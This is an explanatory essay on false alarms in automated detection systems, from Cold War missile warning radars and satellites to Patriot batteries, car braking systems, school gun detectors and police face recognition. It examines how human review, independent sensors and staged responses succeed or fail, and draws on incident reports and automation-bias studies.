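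The US Air Force built the first radar of its Ballistic Missile Early Warning System at Thule, Greenland. According to Ray's official history, *History of BMEWS 1957-1964*, the original requirement was that the system reject false alarms caused by meteors and atmospheric phenomena. Ray's summary of the requirement does not mention the moon.

The search radars at Thule sent out two fans of radio pulses, one 3.5 degrees above the horizon and one at 7 degrees. A computer used an object's passage through the fans to estimate its path and where it would land. The plans also included tracking radars that would follow single objects and reduce false alarms. The Air Force left them out of the first phase to save money. Contractors finished the first tracking radar at Thule in July 1961.

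On 5 October 1960, days after the station began operating, the moon rose through the lower fan and set off the highest alarm level at NORAD, the North American air defence command. Wright's *The Moon and Nuclear War* (2015) says the system reported an attack with 99.9% certainty.

Radar measures distance by the delay of an echo. A missile at the search radar's maximum range of about 4,600 km would return an echo in 0.03 seconds, while the moon's took 2.6 seconds. The radar had sent many more pulses by then, so the moon's echoes looked exactly like those from much nearer missiles, according to Time's *Reaching for the Moon*. More echoes would not have helped, because they all came from the moon.

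The system was supposed to give at least 15 minutes' warning before impact, and Wright estimates that a president would have had perhaps 10 minutes to decide. NORAD's staff treated the alarm as false because no predictions of where missiles would land followed it. The moon also took 20 minutes to climb from the lower fan to the upper one, an implausibly long time for a missile whose whole flight would last 33 to 46 minutes.

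Accounts differ on how calm people were. Ray describes a routine dismissal, while Time describes a "frantic flap" with bombers poised on runways. Wright notes the same disagreement among other sources.

Engineers soon stopped the moon's echoes from reaching the computer, but other false alarms followed. Vehicles near the antennas and test equipment caused electrical interference, and then satellites and their fragments set off alarms in both fans at Thule and at a second station in Alaska. Ray reports a successful fix for each problem, but each fix came only after a false alarm.

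### Sunlight on the clouds

The designers of the Soviet satellite system that raised the alarm in 1983 had thought carefully about false alarms. The satellites scanned above US launch sites for the heat of missile engines. They viewed the sites at a grazing angle so that the atmosphere would absorb most of the sunlight reflected from clouds and snow.

Just after midnight Moscow time on 26 September, the system reported one launch, then four more. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, reconstructed the probable cause, though they call their explanation a guess based on their analysis. Near the autumn equinox, the sun, a missile base in Montana and the satellite lined up so that high clouds could act like mirrors. The viewing angle the designers had chosen normally suppressed sunlight, but in this alignment it made the reflection much stronger.

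If the reconstruction is right, the five apparent launches amounted to one piece of evidence, because they all came from a single alignment of the sun reflected by several clouds. Chatham House adds that readings from other satellites in the same system matched the first warning, and that the console displayed the highest level of reliability. The matching readings are hard to reconcile with an alignment that involved one satellite's position. Chatham House relies mainly on published interviews with the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, so the detail is uncertain.

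Ground radars gave the Soviet leadership up to about 15 minutes' warning, and the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. Chatham House puts the time for checks at eight to 15 minutes. Petrov reported the alarm as false because he reasoned that the United States would not start a war with five missiles, and he distrusted a system that had been rushed into service. Ground radar also showed nothing unusual, according to Physics Today's *nuclear false alarm*.

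The lack of radar detections was weaker evidence of a false alarm than it may seem, because radar could detect missiles only after they had risen above the horizon, minutes later than the satellites could. Until then, the screens would have been blank whether or not an attack was under way, so the likelihood ratio was 1. Petrov's argument about the number of missiles did not depend on either sensor, though it would have failed if the clouds had produced 200 reflections.

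Petrov may not have been the only barrier to a nuclear war, or even the first, though popular accounts often credit him with preventing one. Peace Magazine's *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (2000) reports that the alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (Podvig, 2025) describes several further steps between such an alert and a launch.

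### Patriot batteries in Iraq

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft. Patriot also used rules to identify threats, comparing an object's speed, height and flight path with those of known threats. On 23 March, a battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing its crew of two.

The UK Ministry of Defence's inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), found that Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. The rules for this class covered missiles from around the world, and a descending aircraft could satisfy them. The inquiry concluded that the rules should have been much narrower and based on the weapons Iraq was known to have.

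The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They sent the radio challenge that friendly aircraft should answer automatically, but the Tornado did not reply, probably because its equipment had failed. The battery also lacked the communications to get more information from other units. The crew had learned to react quickly and trust the system, so they fired.

Waiting would probably have helped in this case. According to the inquiry, the Tornado's path was about to change in a way that would have led Patriot to reclassify it. Later observations would have provided new evidence, unlike the moon's repeated echoes. But a crew that believes a missile is heading for its own radar has a strong reason not to wait.

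On 2 April a Patriot missile killed Nathan White, the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18, after operators mistook his aircraft for an Iraqi missile. Earlier, a US F-16 had fired on a Patriot radar that appeared to be targeting it. The Defense Science Board's *Patriot System Performance* (2005), a review for the Pentagon, reported that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over some 60 Patriot units. The batteries had millions of chances to misclassify a friendly aircraft, so even a very low error rate could lead to deaths. The board recommended giving operators more control. Patriot's designers had expected heavy missile attacks, in which fast automatic reactions make more sense than they did with many allied aircraft overhead.

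### Brakes that respond to nothing

Automatic emergency braking, which uses cameras, radar or both, has much less time to decide than a missile crew. A car at 40 mph covers about 18 metres a second, so the system can't spend long confirming an obstacle. If the obstacle doesn't exist, sudden braking can cause a crash with the car behind. Many of these systems use trained neural networks, so gaps and wrong labels in the training data can contribute to false alarms.

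In February 2022 the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation into about 416,000 Tesla cars after 354 complaints of unexpected braking in nine months. It opened a similar investigation into Hondas that month and had widened it to nearly three million vehicles by 2024. Honda suggested that some of the drivers who complained may not have understood the system's limits. Complaints show that drivers experienced a problem, but they don't give a false-alarm rate, because many drivers never complain and some may mistake justified braking for a false alarm.

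The Tesla investigation covered cars from the model years in which the company stopped fitting radar and began to rely on cameras. Losing an independent sensor could have increased false braking, but it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since the Honda system also braked falsely and had both radar and a camera. Radar can also cause false alarms, for example when it detects metal plates in the road.

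A Tesla recall in October 2021 shows why investigators can't infer a data fault from false alarms alone. A software update caused some cars to brake or warn of collisions for no reason. Tesla traced the errors to a communication failure between two computer chips, which made the networks that processed the video run inconsistently. Once the company corrected the software, the same networks worked normally without retraining.

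NHTSA's 2024 rule on automatic braking includes two tests for false activation. A car must drive over a steel plate in one and between two parked cars in the other, without braking by more than 0.25 g, about a quarter of the force of a hard stop. Steel plates and parked cars are known causes of false alarms, so the tests are useful, but a car that passes both may still brake for a shadow or an overhead sign.

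### The crash in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator behind the wheel. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

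The system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, but never as a pedestrian. Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks.

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. In Wald's terms, it kept resetting the likelihood ratio to 1, although it had several seconds of evidence that something was moving across the road.

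The system detected an imminent collision 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had added a one-second delay before emergency manoeuvres, because the software often reacted to hazards that did not exist. During that second, the system held back the planned braking while it checked the hazard or waited for the operator to take over. It began to slow the car and sounded a warning 0.2 seconds before impact.

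The car was travelling at 40 mph and was about 21 metres from the point of impact when it recognised the danger. Without the delay, braking at 7 m/s² with no lag in the brakes would have reduced its speed to about 10 mph by impact. Real brakes take time to build up force, so this is the most that immediate braking could have achieved. Even gentle braking at 2 m/s² from the first detection, about 100 metres away, would have stopped the car in 80 metres, short of the point of impact.

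The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was that the operator was looking at her phone instead of the road, and it listed Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks among the contributing factors. The evidence about the software is unusually good for an incident report, because the car recorded what the system detected and how it responded. This evidence establishes a gap in the design, but not whether the network's training data had too few examples of people pushing bicycles at night, which might explain the changing labels.

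Uber later changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed. This made better use of the early evidence, so the delay was less necessary, and Uber removed it. In the company's simulation, a car with the new software began braking more than four seconds before the collision point.

### Evidence from a different source

A second sensor is most useful when its errors have different causes from the first sensor's. If a satellite warning and a radar warning are each 20 times as likely during an attack as otherwise, and their errors are independent, then getting both warnings is 400 times as likely during an attack. Warnings from two satellites are much weaker evidence if the same reflection can cause a false alarm in both.

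After 1983 the Soviet Union apparently added a satellite over the eastern Atlantic. Forden and colleagues point out that US missile fields were then always visible from two very different angles, at least one of which would be free of reflections at any moment. A school could similarly add a second camera across the corridor, since a clarinet that looks like a rifle from the front may not look like one from the side.

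Matching warnings on several displays count as only one piece of evidence if they come from the same source. On 9 November 1979, screens at three US command posts showed a massive Soviet attack because a simulation had entered the live warning system and all three were repeating its output. The National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) quotes a later account by Robert Gates, a former White House official. In Gates's account, the national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, heard first of 250 missiles and then of 2,200, and was a minute from calling the president when he learned that other warning systems had detected no launches.

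In June 1980 the displays showed two missiles, then none, then 200, and different command posts had different numbers. The Pentagon blamed a faulty computer chip that put a 2 in place of some zeros. This time the disagreement was a clue that the alarm was false, but the officers again checked the original satellite and radar data, which showed no attack.

Forden's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* reviews these two alarms and two others, the one in 1983 and one in 1995, when Russian radar operators thought a Norwegian research rocket resembled a US missile. Forden estimates that each alarm probably lasted less than 10 minutes. In three of the four, satellite data showing no massive attack helped operators conclude that the alarm was false. In the 1983 case, the satellites caused the error. An independent sensor can therefore prevent a disaster or nearly cause one, so operators need a way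 to check each sensor against the others.

The Tempe car, a Volvo, had its own automatic brakes, which used separate sensors. Uber had disabled them while its computer was driving, partly because the two systems might interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its brakes active. They avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own simulations, but they suggest that integrating the second system would have been worth the trouble.

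### Small steps before large ones

A system can make a small response to early evidence and a larger one once it has more. The invented gun detector could alert a guard after three threatening frames and call armed police after seven. But if both steps rely on the same camera and network, a clarinet that the network keeps mistaking for a gun will trigger the police call four frames after the alert. The larger response should therefore require a different kind of evidence.

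In the Soviet launch procedure that Podvig describes, an early-warning alarm could lead the leadership to issue a preliminary command, which opened the channels for a launch order but did not order a launch. The general staff would then wait for confirmation of an attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory. Even with confirmation, the leaders could decide not to respond. Sunlight on clouds might have been enough to prompt the preliminary command, but it could not have supplied the confirmation.

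To be this certain, the Soviet Union would have had to let the first warheads land. It could accept that because it expected enough weapons to survive for a counterattack. In one document that Podvig cites, planners assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive, but that these could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that feared losing all its weapons in a first strike would have had much more reason to act on a warning alone.

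Podvig notes that since 2020 Russian doctrine has explicitly mentioned a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch. He thinks the procedure has probably not changed, since the reasons for it remain. But the doctrine allows for a decision based only on early-warning data, and the Soviet safeguard works only as long as leaders choose to wait for more evidence.

Reversible first steps can save time without committing anyone to the final step. In the false alarm of 3 June 1980, US bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines, and the president's emergency command plane taxied into position at its base. When the sensors showed no sign of an attack, commanders called off further action. If the attack had been real, the bombers would have been minutes closer to take-off.

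According to the National Security Archive, journalists asked the Pentagon in 1980 whether Soviet officers might detect the precautions the US took during a false alarm and respond with their own, setting off a chain reaction. An unnamed defence official could not assure them that this would not happen. Each side could treat the other's precautions as evidence of an attack, even though a faulty chip had prompted them all.

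In a car, the equivalent first step would be to warn the driver and brake lightly for an object that the system can't identify. At Tempe, the system could have done this in the 4.4 seconds between the first detection and the emergency. Light braking is easier to undo than an emergency stop and less likely to cause a crash from behind. But slowing for every unidentified object would annoy passengers and people in the cars behind, and drivers might switch the system off. Designers would still have to count how often the car warns or brakes needlessly.

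## People who check the alerts

Vendors and police forces often answer complaints about false alarms by saying that a person checks each alert before anyone acts on it. That check fails if the reviewer accepts the detector's mistake. It can also fail if the reviewer spots the mistake but the people who respond never hear about it, as happened when armed police were sent to Kenwood High School.

### Nineteen minutes at Kenwood

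On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, aged 16, was eating crisps outside the school while he and three friends waited for a lift home from football practice. Baltimore County Public Schools gives this timeline:

- 7:04 p.m.: Omnilert's system sends an alert for review.
- 7:05 to 7:06 p.m.: Two of the district's safety officials and a school safety facilitator from the county police review the alert and cancel it.
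- 7:17 p.m.: The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours.
- 7:23 p.m.: The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The reviewers needed two minutes at most and got the answer right. Police arrived 17 minutes later anyway.

The Baltimore Banner quotes the state inspector general's explanation of why the principal initially missed the cancellation. The principal received the alert as a text message, followed the link to the video, paused it and enlarged the image. The cancellation came in a second text message, which someone zooming in on a phone screen could easily overlook. The principal also tried to contact the safety staff, but noticed the cancellation only after police had cleared the school grounds.

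The principal had no part in deciding whether the alert was real. The district sends alerts and cancellations to administrators only "for awareness purposes". Fifteen people received this alert, ten of them in the police department, and one of the three people who cancelled it also worked with that department. So at least one person there knew the alert was false well before the patrol cars set off.

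The software had flagged a possible gun and three people had rejected the alert, but the patrol officers were responding to "a suspicious person with a weapon". An officer who heard only that description could not have known how weak the evidence was.

CBS News Baltimore reports that the alert was cancelled after the students were searched. That is probably a mistake, because the district and the students' lawsuit both place the cancellation before the search. According to The New Republic's *Cops Detained Teens at Gunpoint After AI Misidentified Bag of Chips*, the students allege in the lawsuit that the principal sent a screenshot of the footage to a co-worker about ten minutes after the cancellation, and that the co-worker sent it to the police.

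In WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, Allen said that about eight police cars arrived and that officers pointed guns at him, told him to get on his knees and handcuffed him. His grandfather told The Baltimore Banner that Allen is now in therapy and avoids the benches where police stopped him.

### A disputed image

The inspector general blamed the position of Allen's hand for the alert, and the company blamed the lighting on the bag. These accounts overlap, because the inspector general reported that Allen was holding an "unidentified item", presumably the bag, that stuck out a little beyond his fingers. When police showed Allen the image, he disagreed that it looked like a gun.

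The people who reviewed the image disagreed as well. Omnilert told CBS News Baltimore that the image its staff received closely resembled a gun, and that it "was verified and forwarded within seconds" to the district. The district's reviewers then rejected it. Omnilert's staff may have been asking whether the object could be a gun, while the district's reviewers were asking whether it was one.

Omnilert says the system "operated as designed", and the superintendent at the time, Myriam Rogers, defended it in similar terms. That fairly describes the alert and the first few minutes of review. But the text messages to 15 people were also part of the system, and without them the principal would have had nothing to report.

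Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, was unconvinced by the inspector general's finding of no bias. Allen is Black, and Davis doubts that the technology works well on people with dark skin. Comparing false-alarm rates between skin tones could settle that question. Davis also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if Allen and his teammates had been white. Testing the software can't answer this, because it concerns the principal's decision.

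In November 2026 the four students sued the school district and the police, among others. CBS News Baltimore lists Omnilert as a defendant, but The New Republic does not. The students allege unreasonable search and seizure, false arrest, false imprisonment and negligence. They want damages and a court order to stop the district from using Omnilert until it improves its training and procedures. They also allege that one officer told them "AI is not the best", that another thanked them for not running away, and that the principal joked about the incident in text messages afterwards. No court has yet tested these allegations.

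### The clarinet

In December 2025, Lawton Chiles Middle School in Florida received a false alert about a clarinet and went into a "code red" lockdown. ZeroEyes employs analysts who are supposed to confirm each detection before the company notifies a school or the police. Jacobs infers that this human check "apparently failed".

That inference is reasonable, but the article contains no reply from the company, so it's unclear what the analysts saw or what instructions they had. If their job was to pass on anything they could not rule out, they may have followed procedure. An analyst is much more responsible for the outcome after dismissing a real rifle than after forwarding a clarinet, and may forward doubtful images for that reason alone.

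Omnilert's staff let a false alarm through at Kenwood, as reviewers did in Florida. Kenwood differed because Baltimore County had a second group of reviewers, who worked for the schools and made their own decision. Vendor review is still useful, since Omnilert's staff had filtered out most of the objects that the software flagged. It is least useful for the images that look most like guns, which are also the most likely to lead to an armed response.

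Adding a second reviewer, like adding a second sensor, helps only if the two make different mistakes. If almost anyone would mistake the object in an image for a gun, both reviewers probably will too.

### Checking a look-alike

POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, says that an operator verifies a face-search match before investigators receive it. The operator compares the two faces, but the software has already searched millions of photographs for a face that looks like the suspect's, so the operator should expect a strong resemblance even if the person it found is innocent.

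Suppose one photograph in a million resembles a suspect closely enough to fool a careful officer. A database of 19 million photographs would contain about 19 such photographs. If the real offender isn't in the database, the search is likely to put one of these 19 at the top of the list.

An officer's check can be much weaker when a search has selected look-alikes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an officer accepts the right person 90% of the time and a randomly chosen innocent person 2% of the time. The officer's approval would multiply the odds of guilt by 0.90/0.02 = 45, raising a 50% probability to 98%. But if the officer accepts 60% of the look-alikes that a search returns, approval multiplies the odds by only 0.90/0.60 = 1.5, raising a 50% probability to 60%.

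People find this task hard. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, asked participants to find a person among candidates that face recognition software had selected. Participants made errors on more than half of the adult faces, and passport officers who used the software at work did no better than students. Specialist face examiners did better by about 20 percentage points but still made many errors.

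Showing the candidate to a witness in a photo line-up repeats the problem, as the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) explains in a lawsuit quoted in Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him*. An innocent candidate from a face search will resemble the offender. Police then add "fillers", photographs of people known to be innocent, chosen because they resemble the candidate. The candidate may therefore be the only person in the line-up whom software selected for looking like the offender. A witness who picks the face closest to their memory will tend to pick the candidate.

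### Arrests after a match

In January 2026, police arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton for a burglary in Milton Keynes, 100 miles away, and held him for nearly ten hours. According to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*, Choudhury said the man in the footage looked about ten years younger and had lighter skin, a bigger nose and no beard. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest, saying officers had made a visual assessment after the facial recognition match.

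If Choudhury's description is accurate, the officers overlooked differences that a careful comparison should have caught. The national database's software also had a higher false-match rate for Asian faces in testing, but we can't tell from one arrest whether this contributed. Police could search for his photograph because he had been mistakenly arrested once before, in 2021.

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw large sums from a bank. Face recognition software flagged Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee who says she had never been to North Dakota. Biometric Update's *US woman jailed 5 months after facial recognition mismatch, lax police work* reports that an officer appears to have relied on the match and a comparison with Lipps's driving licence photograph and social media accounts.

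Prosecutors then reviewed the case and, according to Fargo's police chief, David Zibolski, found enough evidence for charges. But if the file contained only a match and a comparison of photographs, they were assessing the same resemblance again. Lipps spent at least four months in jail. Bank records that her lawyer requested showed her buying cigarettes in Tennessee at the time of the fraud. She came home to unpaid bills and later lost her house and car. The prosecutors dropped the charges but can bring the case again.

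Jalil Richardson spent 86 days in custody over a stolen car that someone had sold in Jacksonville, Florida. Software had rated him an 85% match to a man in footage from a car park, which does not mean there was an 85% chance that he was that man. Richardson lived 400 miles away in Charlotte, North Carolina, and his time cards showed that he had been at work during the sale. He says the arrest cost him his job, his house and custody of two of his children.

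The Jacksonville Sheriff's Office replied that it was "incorrect to assume" that face recognition had been the deciding factor. Reason could identify only one other step, a photo line-up that investigators showed to the witness and his brother. Even if both had picked Richardson, they could have been responding to the same resemblance that produced the software match. Sheriff T.K. Waters had said of an earlier case that he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face match as the only grounds for an arrest. In that case, software had flagged Robert Dillon, who lived 300 miles from the scene. The ACLU is now suing over his arrest.

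By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people in the United States whom police had arrested since 2019 after a false face match. The true number could be higher, because people may never learn that a face search led to their arrest. The error rate is unknown, because nobody has published the number of arrests that followed correct matches. All four people described here lived far from the crime. This may partly reflect how such cases come to light, since someone who lives nearby and has no time cards would find it much harder to prove a mistake.

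### What the UK inspectors found

Wilding and Boffey report that, as of November 2025, British police forces had not reported any wrongful arrests from face searches of the national database. Police arrested Choudhury two months later.

The police inspectorate's report of November 2026 suggests why the earlier figure was weak evidence. Some investigators did not know that a match is intelligence, not evidence, or that they must make further enquiries before acting on it. Inspectors found a small number of cases in which officers had relied too heavily on the technology, "which led to inappropriate investigative action", according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. Experienced investigators generally understood the limits, but Biometric Update reports that less experienced ones are more likely to request searches.

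The Home Office surveyed 779 users of the national database at about the same time. A match does not meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but roughly a third of respondents thought it did or were unsure. Nearly two-thirds could not recall any training on face recognition in the past year. Only 13% of eligible users took part, so they may not be typical, though volunteers are unlikely to be the users least interested in the subject.

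Forces are also supposed to audit 1% of their face-search records. LBC reports that only 12 of the 43 forces in England and Wales had audited at least that share. Another 22 had submitted incomplete figures or none, seven had not appointed an auditor, and two had auditors who could not access the database. A force that doesn't audit its searches could make wrongful arrests without noticing a pattern.

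Big Brother Watch called it alarming that officers were treating matches as "bona fide evidence". The inspectorate, HMICFRS, used more cautious wording and also described the technology as a valuable investigative tool when police use it properly. Its 16 recommendations include clearer national standards, closer supervision and better training for investigators.

### Automation bias

Knowing that the software had matched two faces might sway even a reviewer who could tell them apart. Psychologists call this automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and discount evidence against it. In flight-simulator experiments by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues in the 1990s, pilots received a false alert instructing them to shut down an engine. All of them did so, although they said in interviews that they would not shut one down on the basis of such an alert.

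Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, asked 27 radiologists to place 50 breast X-rays in the standard categories of cancer risk. Each X-ray came with a suggested category, supposedly from an AI system but actually chosen by the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The table shows how often the radiologists chose the right category.

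| Experience | Correct suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---:|---:|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

The least experienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that overstated the risk, which is equivalent to confirming a false alarm. Experience helped, but even the most experienced group was wrong more than half the time when the suggestion was wrong. The setting was artificial, since no patient's treatment depended on the answers and a hospital might soon stop trusting a system that was wrong 30% of the time.

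*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) reports a much larger experiment on a military task, in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answers. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust its advice. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The participants were members of the public, not soldiers, so the results are better evidence of how knowledge affects trust than of how often a trained crew would make a mistake. They suggest that a short introductory course could make a reviewer too trusting.

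A more recent trial supports that concern. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) tested 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the advice on three of the cases. Those doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for the others. The trial was small. It shows that the training had not removed the effect, but it can't show whether the training had reduced it, because there was no group of untrained doctors for comparison.

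Reviewers of school gun alerts may have the opposite problem, if alarm fatigue leads them to dismiss a real gun. The two problems need different remedies, so an agency needs to know which one its reviewers have. It could find out by mixing test cases with known answers into the real alerts.

### Reviews that add information

The most useful check looks for evidence the detector did not use. Time cards and bank records can clear an innocent person who closely resembles the offender. If such records gave an alibi to 80% of innocent candidates and almost no offenders, checking them before an arrest would prevent about 80% of wrongful arrests, while a second look at the photographs might prevent very few. The burglary, the bank fraud and the car sale were all over before police ran a search, so investigators had time to check these records.

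A school has less time and fewer sources. Staff could look at a second camera or watch the live video for longer, and usually someone nearby could see what the student is holding. Sending one of them to look is quick, but dangerous if the student has a real gun.

Blind judgement makes a visual check more independent. Before seeing any candidate, an officer could write down the suspect's apparent age, nose shape and facial hair from the footage. In Choudhury's case, that list might have made the missing beard harder to dismiss. The officer could then compare several faces without knowing which one the software had ranked first. Based on the ACLU's argument, police could also choose line-up fillers who resemble the person in the footage as closely as the candidate does. If all six people in a line-up were equally good look-alikes, a witness who simply picked the best resemblance would choose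 an innocent candidate about one time in six.

Adding reviewers without changing what they see is less promising. Skitka, Mosier and colleagues found that two-person teams were no better than individuals at noticing when an automated aid had failed. Holding people accountable for the accuracy of their decisions did reduce their errors, but police forces can't do this if they don't record what happened after each match.

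At Kenwood, the reviewers' judgement was sound, but the messaging needs fixing. The inspector general recommended that the district review how many people receive alerts, that staff use Omnilert's app in place of text messages, and that executives and police train together twice a year. The district accepted the recommendations. It had told investigators that principals received training before the system went live, but could not produce attendance records.

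A better design would also replace the image with the word "cancelled" as soon as reviewers reject an alert, so that anyone who opened the link later would see the decision first. This wouldn't change a screenshot that someone had already passed on, but a police dispatcher who received one could still call the district's safety office before sending armed officers. The office had known for 11 minutes at 7:17 p.m. that there was no gun.
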